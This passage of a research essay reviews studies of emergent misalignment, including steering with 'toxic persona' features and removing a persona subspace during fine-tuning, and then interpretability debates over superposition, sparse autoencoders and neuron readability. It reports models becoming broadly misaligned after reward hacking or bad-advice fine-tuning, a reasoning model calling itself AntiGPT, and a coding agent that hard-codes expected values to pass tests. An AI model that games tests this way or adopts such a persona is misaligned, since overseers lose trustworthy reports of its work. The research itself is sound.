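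A result in *Shallow Beliefs* fits the persona account less well. Marks and colleagues argue that a model can learn facts about its own character from documents as well as from examples. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, and the model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. Documents might therefore protect a model from the effects of reward hacking, much as an explicit request does. *Shallow Beliefs* tested this with synthetic documents. Behavioural tests suggested that the model had adopted the intended belief, but reward hacking still increased misalignment. Perhaps the belief was too superficial to matter, as the title implies. Alternatively, what a model can state about itself may be less closely connected to what governs its behaviour than the persona account assumes.

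### Persona features inside the model

If this account is right, the model's representation of a bad character should become more active during fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues looked for such a representation in GPT-4o's middle layer, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most.

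A feature can become more active without causing anything, so they also steered the model with each of the 1,000. For a feature with direction d, steering replaces the activation vector h at every token with

h′ = h + αd

where α sets the strength. A positive α adds more of the feature and a negative one takes some away. Wang and colleagues adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent. In the end they had ten features that could make the original GPT-4o misaligned when added and make the fine-tuned models better behaved when subtracted.

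The most powerful of the ten features responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters and to role-play prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards. Wang and colleagues named it "toxic persona". Steering with it made the original model answer like a comically evil character. The rise in its activation also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one across the subjects they compared. Its activation even rose in the GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on tests, although that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

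Several of the other features concern sarcasm, and the features differ in their effects. The toxic persona feature makes the model recommend illegal acts more often but doesn't increase factual errors, whereas a feature for satire does increase them. So the cause is more than one feature, but only a small fraction of the 2.1 million.

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for bad answers. The model had no examples to copy, yet it also became broadly misaligned. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and in those steps the resulting models sometimes referred to themselves as another character, such as a "bad boy" or AntiGPT. This suggests that the training drew on something the models already contained.

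*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, by Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues, reached a similar result in 2025 without an autoencoder. They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning that keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains only a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

B and A are thin matrices, and their shared inner dimension, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters using a rank-one correction. They subtracted the model's average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned answers to get a direction. Adding this direction to the original model's activations made it misaligned. Removing it from the activations of models fine-tuned on different bad data made them better aligned, so the separate fine-tunes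 must have shared something.

All of those models had the same starting point, which could explain part of the resemblance. Drake and Eberstadt therefore transferred a direction between two models that shared only their pretraining. It produced misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions, a real but small effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared four open models before and after fine-tuning. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for text associated with the features that mattered, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

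However, interpretability research may be biased towards this kind of explanation. Marks and colleagues note that features formed in pretraining and later reused may be easier to interpret than features formed afterwards. If so, researchers using current methods will tend to find familiar characters and overlook anything less familiar.

### A subspace found before the fine-tuning

Most of these studies identified their directions in a model that was already misaligned, or by comparing that model with the original, so the directions might be by-products of the fine-tuning. In July 2026 Nadaf, an independent researcher, tried to rule this out by identifying a direction before any harmful fine-tuning, in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model already trained as an assistant.

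Nadaf had the model write a response under a neutral instruction, then ran that response through the model twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction that described the speaker as careful. Because the response was the same in both runs, any difference in the activations must come from the description. Nadaf extracted four directions from many such differences for each of four domains, including medicine and code. Each domain's four directions span a small subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional residual stream.

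The four subspaces were much alike, with an average overlap of 0.51 on a scale where 1 means identical. Random subspaces of the same size would overlap by about 0.0008. Nadaf built a subspace for writing style in the same way, and about 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside it.

The main experiment removed this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace, the operation is

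h′ = h − UUᵀh

The second term is the part of h that lies in the subspace, so h′ has none of it left. For the reverse experiment, Nadaf took the original model, without any fine-tuning, and added the subspace to its activations in increasing doses. The results for the two experiments and their controls were as follows:

| Treatment | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
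| Same, with the persona subspace removed from activations | 0.0% |
| Same, with a random subspace of equal rank removed | 27.5% |
| Same, with the persona subspace removed from weight gradients | 26.6% |
| No fine-tuning, persona subspace added at the highest planned dose | 45.4% |

In the second row, none of the answers to the 83 test questions were misaligned. In the last row, misalignment rose with the dose, from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6% and then 19.8%, while at least 98% of answers remained coherent. A random vector of the same length had no such effect.

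In the weight-gradient experiment, Nadaf left the activations alone and instead stopped the weights from changing along the subspace. This made almost no difference compared with a similar run without the restriction, which reached 26.7%. Weight changes in other directions can evidently still push the activations into the subspace. The two experiments trained different sets of weights, so the comparison is imperfect. But the persona part made up only 0.3% of the total change in the weights, and three attempts to edit it out after training also failed. A cause that is compact in a network's activations can therefore be hard to isolate in its weights.

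The treated model also stopped giving the bad advice it had been fine-tuned to give, which seriously complicates the 0.0% result. Its score for giving that advice fell from 0.90 to zero. Nadaf acknowledges that the procedure may have removed the model's capacity to represent a bad character of any kind. That would still connect the subspace to misalignment, but it would mean the procedure removed much more than one fault. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model was generating answers, misalignment fell by just 36%. Either the trained model could produce the same behaviour in other ways or the later intervention was weaker.

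The experiment also covers only one model, which had already been trained as an assistant. It shows that the structure existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but not that pretraining created it.

### When the effect fails to appear

Emergent misalignment is less dependable than the first reports might suggest. When Nadaf fine-tuned models on Betley and colleagues' data, those trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time. Those trained on the educational version, the control that is supposed to prevent the effect, did no better, at 4.5% to 8.0%. Nadaf did find the expected difference in the first training step, which pushed the model further towards misaligned answers when the code came without the educational framing. But that difference was only about 7% of the push the two versions had in common, and a first step on harmless conversation pushed the model even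 further in that direction than one on insecure code.

The fine-tuning method also matters. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code using either LoRA or full fine-tuning, which can change all the weights. With LoRA, 3.4% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning, even though the fully fine-tuned model still learned the narrow task. They suggest that a small correction like LoRA's has to rely on a shortcut the network already contains, such as a bad persona, while full fine-tuning has room to learn insecure coding without that shortcut. But full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice did cause broad misalignment, so capacity alone does not determine whether misalignment spreads. Steering the model away from the persona direction during that training made the misalignment worse.

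In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) questioned how well researchers understand recovery from misalignment. Wang and colleagues had reported that little more than a hundred examples of secure code almost completely cured a misaligned GPT-4o. Rao and colleagues trained the same Qwen model that Nadaf used, alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to restore the model, which then stayed aligned even after more training on risky advice. They later noticed that their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could make the model misaligned again.

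This is a useful warning that superficial properties of a dataset can be mistaken for lasting changes in a model's character, but it doesn't show that answer length causes misalignment. Nadaf replies that Rao and colleagues generated the longer answers for their own safe phase, and that these answers were not in the earlier studies' data. Rao and colleagues also reproduced the original effect. They also criticise earlier work that connected a sudden turn in the direction of the LoRA weights with the onset of misalignment. They saw such a turn once, but the model's answers did not change at the same time, so the turn seems to be an unreliable sign of that onset.

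Bad data may not even be required. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones also caused some. Good chemistry answers don't seem like evidence that their writer is a villain, so part of the effect may come from fine-tuning in general, as Nadaf's result with harmless conversation also suggests.

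### One cause or several?

The persona account would be less convincing if "misalignment" were a name for several unrelated changes. Domingues and colleagues tested this with separate measures of eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and help with dangerous activities. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them on subjects other than the one in the training data. For each behaviour, they expressed the change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

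shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 50% of cases before fine-tuning and in 60% afterwards, for example, the shift is 0.2.

A single overall rate hid differences in behaviour. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 in at least one behaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average rate of zero on those questions across the eight models, yet it increased discrimination by 0.18. The effect of fine-tuning also depended on the starting model, with an average shift of 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B but 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Domingues and colleagues suspect that LoRA had little influence on Qwen3.8-27B because of its unusual architecture, in which only 16 of the 64 layers use full attention. If so, the small shift reflects the fine-tuning method more than the model's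 character.

These results count against the idea that one "evil" direction explains everything. They fit better with Wang and colleagues' ten features, which different datasets activated in different combinations. But Domingues and colleagues measured only behaviour, and they regard the cause as still contested. Their method also cannot fully separate dishonesty from lost knowledge, since a less capable model will also give more wrong answers.

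Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for common causes among attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a transformer layer. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice, which gave them three misaligned models. They then copied the output of one head at a time from each misaligned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the original's activations towards misalignment. Of the 368 heads they tested, three were in the top five for all three models.

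They then did the reverse, and replaced the output of the top five heads in each misaligned model with the output of the same heads in the original:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Five heads clearly account for a large part of the effect in two of the models and a smaller part in the third. They are not a complete circuit, because the rest of the effect must come from elsewhere. The exact percentages deserve little weight because they come from only nine test questions and one small model. On balance, the comparison supports a partly shared mechanism.

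Zhang and colleagues asked whether a different way of training could teach a model the narrow task equally well without making it bad in general. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and varied how the size of the training steps changed over time, hoping that some runs would settle on a different solution. They found no run with similar or lower loss on the financial advice but clearly better alignment elsewhere, and the apparent differences between runs shrank as they sampled more answers.

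This is unsurprising on the persona account, since a generally bad character may be the easiest solution for training to find. It is discouraging for anyone hoping to avoid the problem by adjusting the training schedule. But a failed search does not rule out a better solution, and Drake and Eberstadt seem to have found one in a different setting, using full fine-tuning on insecure code.

Zhang and colleagues also noticed that some questions drew far more harmful answers than others. Using a model's activations on each question before the harmful fine-tuning, they could predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in how harmless its answers would be afterwards. So how harmful the answers to a question become depends partly on what the network already contained and partly on the new data.

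Researchers could make these predictions because they already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment from a model's answers, without examining its activations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their search was relatively easy because they had a known fault, questions that reliably brought it out, and copies of the model from before and after a short period of training. Nadaf's subspace was present before the fine-tuning, but even Nadaf knew from earlier work that a reckless persona was worth extracting. A surprising and wide-ranging effect can have a fairly compact internal cause, but here researchers found the cause only after seeing the effect.

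## Are large networks too tangled to read?

To find a fault that nobody has noticed, researchers would have to read a network more generally, and its neurons are the obvious place to start. If every neuron responded to one recognisable thing, a researcher could see which neurons were active on an input, follow the weights between them and work out how the network reached its answer.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) showed in *Zoom In* that researchers can sometimes trace meaningful algorithms through a large network's weights. They did so in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google introduced in 2014. But some of its neurons were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several seemingly unrelated things. The most famous one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A researcher cannot tell from its activation alone whether the network has detected a cat or a car,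 and any circuit that runs through it is ambiguous too.

Language models looked harder to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated how well they could explain the neurons of a small one-layer model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. The same year, OpenAI researchers used an automated method and found that about 1.7% of the neurons in a language model were interpretable, even by their most generous measure. By then most of the field had accepted an explanation called superposition.

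### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition means that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, by giving the features overlapping directions. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this from having polysemantic neurons. Suppose one feature raises two neurons together, while a second feature raises the first neuron and lowers the other. Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the two features lie at right angles in a two-dimensional space, so a change of coordinates separates them perfectly. No change of coordinates could perfectly separate three features in that space.

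To study when this happens, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of features through too few dimensions and then recover it. The list x holds the strength of each feature, and most entries are zero most of the time. The network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where h has fewer entries than x. Each column of W is the direction that stands for one feature. ReLU is the name of the common φ described earlier, which turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts W and b to make x′ as close to x as possible.

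With three features, two dimensions and a bias b of zero, the best arrangement spreads the features' directions evenly, 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network multiplies h by that feature's direction. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so every active feature adds −0.5 to the reading of each of the others.

| Active features | Readings before the ReLU | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
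| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the ReLU removes the interference and the network recovers the list exactly. With two, each comes out as 0.5 instead of 1. With three, the directions cancel and each comes out as 0.

Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often features occur together. Let each feature be active with probability p, independently of the others. A network could instead store two features perfectly and always report zero for the third, which gives an average squared error of p. The triangle has an error of 0.5 when exactly two features are active and 3 when all three are, so its average is

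0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

If p is 5%, the triangle's error is about 0.004, compared with 0.05 for the network that drops a feature. If p is above roughly 46%, dropping a feature is better. Elhage and colleagues found that their trained networks switch abruptly between storing features separately and storing them in superposition, which they call a phase change. The features also form regular shapes, including triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons. The researchers cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

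A real network has far more dimensions. The residual stream of the Qwen model that Nadaf studied has 5,120, and two random directions in a space that size typically overlap by only about 0.014. A network can therefore represent many more than 5,120 features with little interference between any two. But the interference adds up, and with a hundred other features active in random directions, a reading of one feature would typically be off by about 0.14.

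If networks do this, the features are still there, but nobody can find them by looking at neurons one at a time. Worse, many arrangements of features could be almost equally good, so we would learn little about how the network works from seeing which features share a neuron.

### What a sparse autoencoder recovers

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the packing. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model, record the activation vectors h at one layer, and train a second network to rewrite each vector as a short list of features:

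f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

The list f is much longer than h, often many times longer, and each column of W_d is the direction of one feature in the dictionary. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds an amount proportional to the strength of each active feature. The constant λ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

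The triangle shows why the penalty is necessary. Its three directions sum to zero, so a vector that contains only the first feature can also be written as twice the first plus one each of the second and third. Both descriptions rebuild the vector perfectly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first, which is the correct description.

The penalty also distorts what the autoencoder finds. For a feature of true strength a that overlaps with nothing else, the value of f that minimises (a − f)² + λf is a − λ/2. The autoencoder therefore underestimates the strength of every feature and misses those weaker than λ/2. Newer versions avoid some of this by limiting the number of active features instead of penalising their strength, but they still have to leave something out.

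How much is missing depends on how it is measured. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a running series of notes, Bushnaq (2024) estimated the effect of replacing the original vectors with the rebuilt ones at one layer of a language model. The model then usually predicts text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Studying a circuit would require autoencoders at several layers, which could make the damage worse. Bushnaq thought many people had missed this because papers reported the loss on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same on that scale as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, although the first undoes much more training. Leo Gao, another interpretability researcher, basically agreed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the point was true but that converting the loss to computation was difficult.

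These 2024 estimates concern the autoencoders of that time, but any such approximation leaves something out that may matter for the behaviour in question.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped describe the cat-and-car neuron, withdrew the conclusion that he and others had drawn from it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers can study neurons directly and mostly do not need to untangle them first. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay an informal working hypothesis. It drew attention well outside the field.

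According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news site's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts. *Zoom In* also presented a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across several unrelated dog neurons. It interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing the car feature in those neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the required structure.

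He proposes replacing superposition with what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that first detects one thing comes to detect related things as training goes on. One neuron in a language model at first detected the letters "iy". It then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", a phrase that does not contain "iy". Someone who had watched these changes could explain every part of what would otherwise look like an arbitrary mixture.

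The two accounts give different reasons why items share a neuron. Under superposition, unrelated items share one because they rarely occur at the same time and so do not interfere. Under recursive generalization, items share a neuron because they are connected, and a researcher can use that connection to infer something about what the network has learned.

Cammarata supports this with a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. Neurons in such models can activate positively or negatively, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. He found similar results in mixture-of-experts models and in much larger models.

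The figures depend on several choices, as he admits. One is how weak an activation to count. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to people associated with the president. Another is what to count as one concept, for example whether similar idioms in two languages are one or two. The tools can also make a neuron look more tangled than it is. When Cammarata looked into the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated jobs, he found that it was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The auditing tool had missed this because it only checked the preceding text.

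Explanations of this kind are easy to invent, because an ingenious reader can connect most pairs of things and "related offshoot" is a loose category. A V shape explains the cat-and-car neuron well if other V shapes also activate it and cats photographed from behind do not. Watching a neuron develop during training is a better safeguard than looking for a common theme afterwards, because it shows the order in which the responses appeared. But the 90% figure comes from judgements about finished neurons.

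### An image model that became readable

The essay's most useful evidence for interpretable design again concerns InceptionV1. When researchers first examined its last layer, they could interpret almost none of the neurons. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, using architectural improvements that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret, and he describes it as the first non-trivial network that he feels he mostly understands.

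Better tools could account for some of this, since he thinks weak tools had made the old layers look more chaotic than they were. But when he retrained the original architecture, its deep layers still came out messy, so the architecture itself seems to make a large difference. He thinks flaws in the original design made neurons in the later layers grow too far into neighbouring territory.

He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. All of them were broadly readable, and the smaller ones had coarser concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large one has separate neurons for particular kinds. If superposition were the reason for polysemantic neurons, the smallest networks should have been the most tangled, since they have the fewest neurons for what they must represent.

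Engineers introduced these changes to improve learning, and readability came as a side effect. Because the changes improved both in this case, they weaken the argument from competition, which assumes that a developer has to give up performance to get a network that people can follow.

However, this is only one image classifier, and it is small by present standards. It sorts pictures into a fixed set of categories, so we would expect its last layer to contain neurons for recognisable objects. A language model also has to represent plans, beliefs and grammatical relations, which may not have names. The 99–100% figure also depends on what Cammarata considers easy to interpret.

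### Measurements in a large language model

The essay had a technical companion on November 10, 2026. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts with 35 billion parameters. Cammarata is one of the co-authors. A neuron in this model is slightly more complicated than the one described earlier. It multiplies two readings of the token's vector x:

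activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU is a smoothed version of the ReLU. The first factor works as a gate that is nearly closed when g · x is well below zero. The second factor can have either sign, which is why these neurons have two poles. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed output vector and adds the result to the residual stream.

Tigges and colleagues first tested how many of these activations the model needs. They set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero on every token, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, those above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Researchers who want to know what a neuron does can therefore concentrate on the cases where it is strongly active, where its behaviour is also easiest to describe.

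Next they looked at what each neuron does inside circuits. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activations into "modes" with similar patterns. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron mostly concerns Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

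Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested these descriptions in three ways. First, another model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Second, a model used the description to simulate the neuron token by token. The researchers switched the neuron off, which raised the loss, then substituted the simulated activations. For strong activations, this reversed 73% of the increase in loss that they considered repairable. Third, new text written from the description activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

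The last test is the most impressive, because a vague or mistaken description would probably not produce record activations. The 95% is less demanding than it sounds, because random text is mostly about something else and a description only has to get the general subject right. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of a hundred, a judge that is wrong 5% of the time in both directions would raise about five false alarms for every correct detection. The 73% is a share of what the researchers could have repaired in the strong range, not of everything the neuron does.

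The 2.9% also needs careful interpretation. Bushnaq's warning about linear scales applies to neurons as much as to autoencoders, since a small rise in loss late in training can undo much of the model's training. Tigges and colleagues call the effect on the model's capabilities modest, which seems fair for ordinary text, but an average over ordinary text may miss a rare behaviour that depends on weak activations.

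Researchers also need to compare any explanation found this way with a case in which there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The standard analysis of the time did not correct for the number of comparisons. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. They want researchers to test every explanation against explicit alternatives. Tigges and colleagues ran a check of this sort by using random directions as a baseline.

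### Other evidence for neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (January 2026) returned to neurons before Goodfire did. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* showed that neurons in the feedforward layers describe a model as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do, and used this to trace circuits directly between neurons. This sparsity removes one of the main reasons for training a second network to interpret the first.

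Shone and Dunlap (2026), both at Anthropic, offer an explanation for why neurons had seemed so confusing in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Earlier researchers mostly looked at what makes a neuron fire, while Shone and Dunlap looked at what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks like a textbook polysemantic neuron because it fires on text about a password-cracking program and also on text about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the token "John", because the program is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention the name.

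They estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also tested the idea that a network spreads each fact over so many neurons that nobody can read it. Making a model get a fact wrong usually did require changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. This suggests that a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be readable. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that such neurons can also detect harmful text, though usually less well than trained classifiers.

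Short descriptions of neurons can also be incomplete. Someone who knows that the "John" neuron adds "John" still needs the context to know which John is involved, and the model must get that information from other neurons.

### More neurons in larger models

All of Tigges and colleagues' sparsity figures come from one model. On November 28, 2026, a group that publishes as inneratom-ai reported the same kind of measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters (*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). They let the loss rise by at most 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model has to keep on every token.

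Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grows 36-fold over the same range, so the number that matters for each token still rises steeply. It rises in all four families of dense models, which are models without experts:

| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
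|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

At one description per second, a person would need more than three days to read about the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma model uses for a single token. An AI agent could do it much faster, and many of the neurons are probably irrelevant to any particular question. This is still a serious qualification, because by this measure a network can use a smaller proportion of its neurons as it grows and yet become harder to read in full.

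inneratom-ai also question the headline figure for Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router had chosen. They left alone a further expert that processes every token. With that shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. If one ranks all of them together, it needs 12% to stay within the same loss. Neither figure makes the model look dense, but both are well above 7.8%.

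Neurons inside experts look unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, in two mixtures of experts, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends less on the identity of the token. This may not matter much to someone reading the network, since the router is always there and modular designs are meant to make each part simpler by sorting the inputs. But a description of an expert's neuron may hold only for the kind of text that normally reaches that expert.

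None of this tests whether people can describe 90% of neurons correctly. inneratom-ai plan a separate study of that claim.

### The residual stream may still be crowded

Even if neurons are readable, superposition may exist elsewhere in the network. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026), published the day before the test on 23 models, suggests that a typical transformer compresses features in its residual stream but not in its MLP (feedforward) neurons. This applies to networks close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress features.

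Linsefors gives four reasons to doubt that there is superposition among neurons in the feedforward layers. Superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. The residual stream needs compression far more than these layers do. A network could in theory correct the errors, but the drawbacks would probably outweigh the benefits. Finally, a Goodfire method that splits a network's weights into components found fewer working components in the feedforward layers than neurons, whereas superposition would lead one to expect more.

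The numbers for Gemma illustrate the second reason. If 286,000 neurons are 21.5% of the total, the largest model has about 1.3 million. All of them write to a residual stream with only a few thousand dimensions, so their output directions must overlap. The toy model also passes many features through a narrow space, and it describes this bottleneck much better than it describes the neurons. On this reading, Elhage and colleagues identified a real effect, but it was a mistake to use it to explain the neurons.

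Crowding in the residual stream creates unwanted connections between neurons. If an earlier neuron writes along direction a and a later one reads along direction b, the strength of their connection is the product b · a. Because the directions overlap, this is rarely exactly zero, even where a connection serves no purpose. In the triangle, every feature has a connection of −0.5 to each of the others, and none of these is useful. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

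These weights make a circuit diagram misleading even when every part is labelled accurately, because a strong connection may suggest a function that does not exist. To study them, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and scored each connection by how much it affects the output and whether that effect helps. Anthropic researchers had earlier noticed that many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku join features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Such connections do nothing on that text, so a researcher would reasonably delete them from the diagram, but an unusual input might activate both features at once. Misbehaviour could plausibly arise this way in the rare cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott, though nobody has shown that it does.

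### Describing the parts and predicting the whole

A list of accurate descriptions counts against the view that large networks are simply inscrutable. But at ten words for each pole, a list covering Gemma's 1.3 million neurons would run to about 26 million words, the length of a few hundred novels. This is consistent with the pessimists' second premise, that a complete explanation is too long for anyone to grasp. The list also would not yet explain how the neurons act together.

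In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), John Hewitt of Columbia University shows that knowing what each part does alone can badly mislead us about what the parts do together. The hypothesis is that a direction in a model's activations stands for a concept. If so, adding more of the direction should strengthen the concept, and adding two directions should give both concepts at once. Hewitt trained one steering vector that makes a common language model do four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it is applied. He also trained two vectors that each make the model do a different task when used alone, but a third, unrelated task when added together.

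Hewitt trained these vectors to behave strangely, so they do not show that a network's own neurons combine in this way. Steering with ordinary directions often works as expected, and the experiments on emergent misalignment depended on that. But Hewitt's result shows that researchers have to check each time, because someone who had carefully described each vector on its own would have predicted the wrong behaviour for the pair.

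Much of the disagreement about Cammarata's essay seems to come from this difference. *Media Monitor* reports three replies from the MIT Technology Review article, all made before the companion paper appeared. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and thought it left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but saw no major change to the overall picture.

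Potts's complaint is weaker now that Tigges and colleagues have supplied measurements. Hilton's figure is far from Cammarata's 90%, but the two are about different things. Cammarata estimates how many neurons have a recognisable main function. If understanding a model means being able to explain why it gave one answer rather than another, or predict what it would do in a new situation, someone could label 90% of its neurons and still understand very little. Neither number comes from an agreed measure of understanding, and Hilton's is best taken as an expert's impression of how much remains to be understood. Cammarata accepts that his findings are not a full solution and that nobody knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

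In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) proposes testing an explanation of a model by whether it helps a researcher predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would. A neuron that fires on text about Colorado hardly passes this test, because anyone can see that the text is about Colorado. For this reason, testingthewaters asks which texts Goodfire used and lists kinds of input on which the method might fail. These include patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, strange tokens known to confuse models, the developers' own instructions to the model, and prompts written to defeat its safeguards.

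The coding agent from the beginning would be a good subject for such a test. It presumably has neurons that respond to test files, expected values and writing code. Descriptions of these neurons could be correct without revealing that the agent will copy an expected value into its program when it cannot find a real solution. To predict that, a researcher would need to know how strongly each neuron fires in that situation and what the later layers do with the combination. Tigges and colleagues can simulate one neuron at a time with some success, but this is far from simulating the several hundred thousand that may contribute to one token.

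## Can a network be trained with few enough connections to follow?

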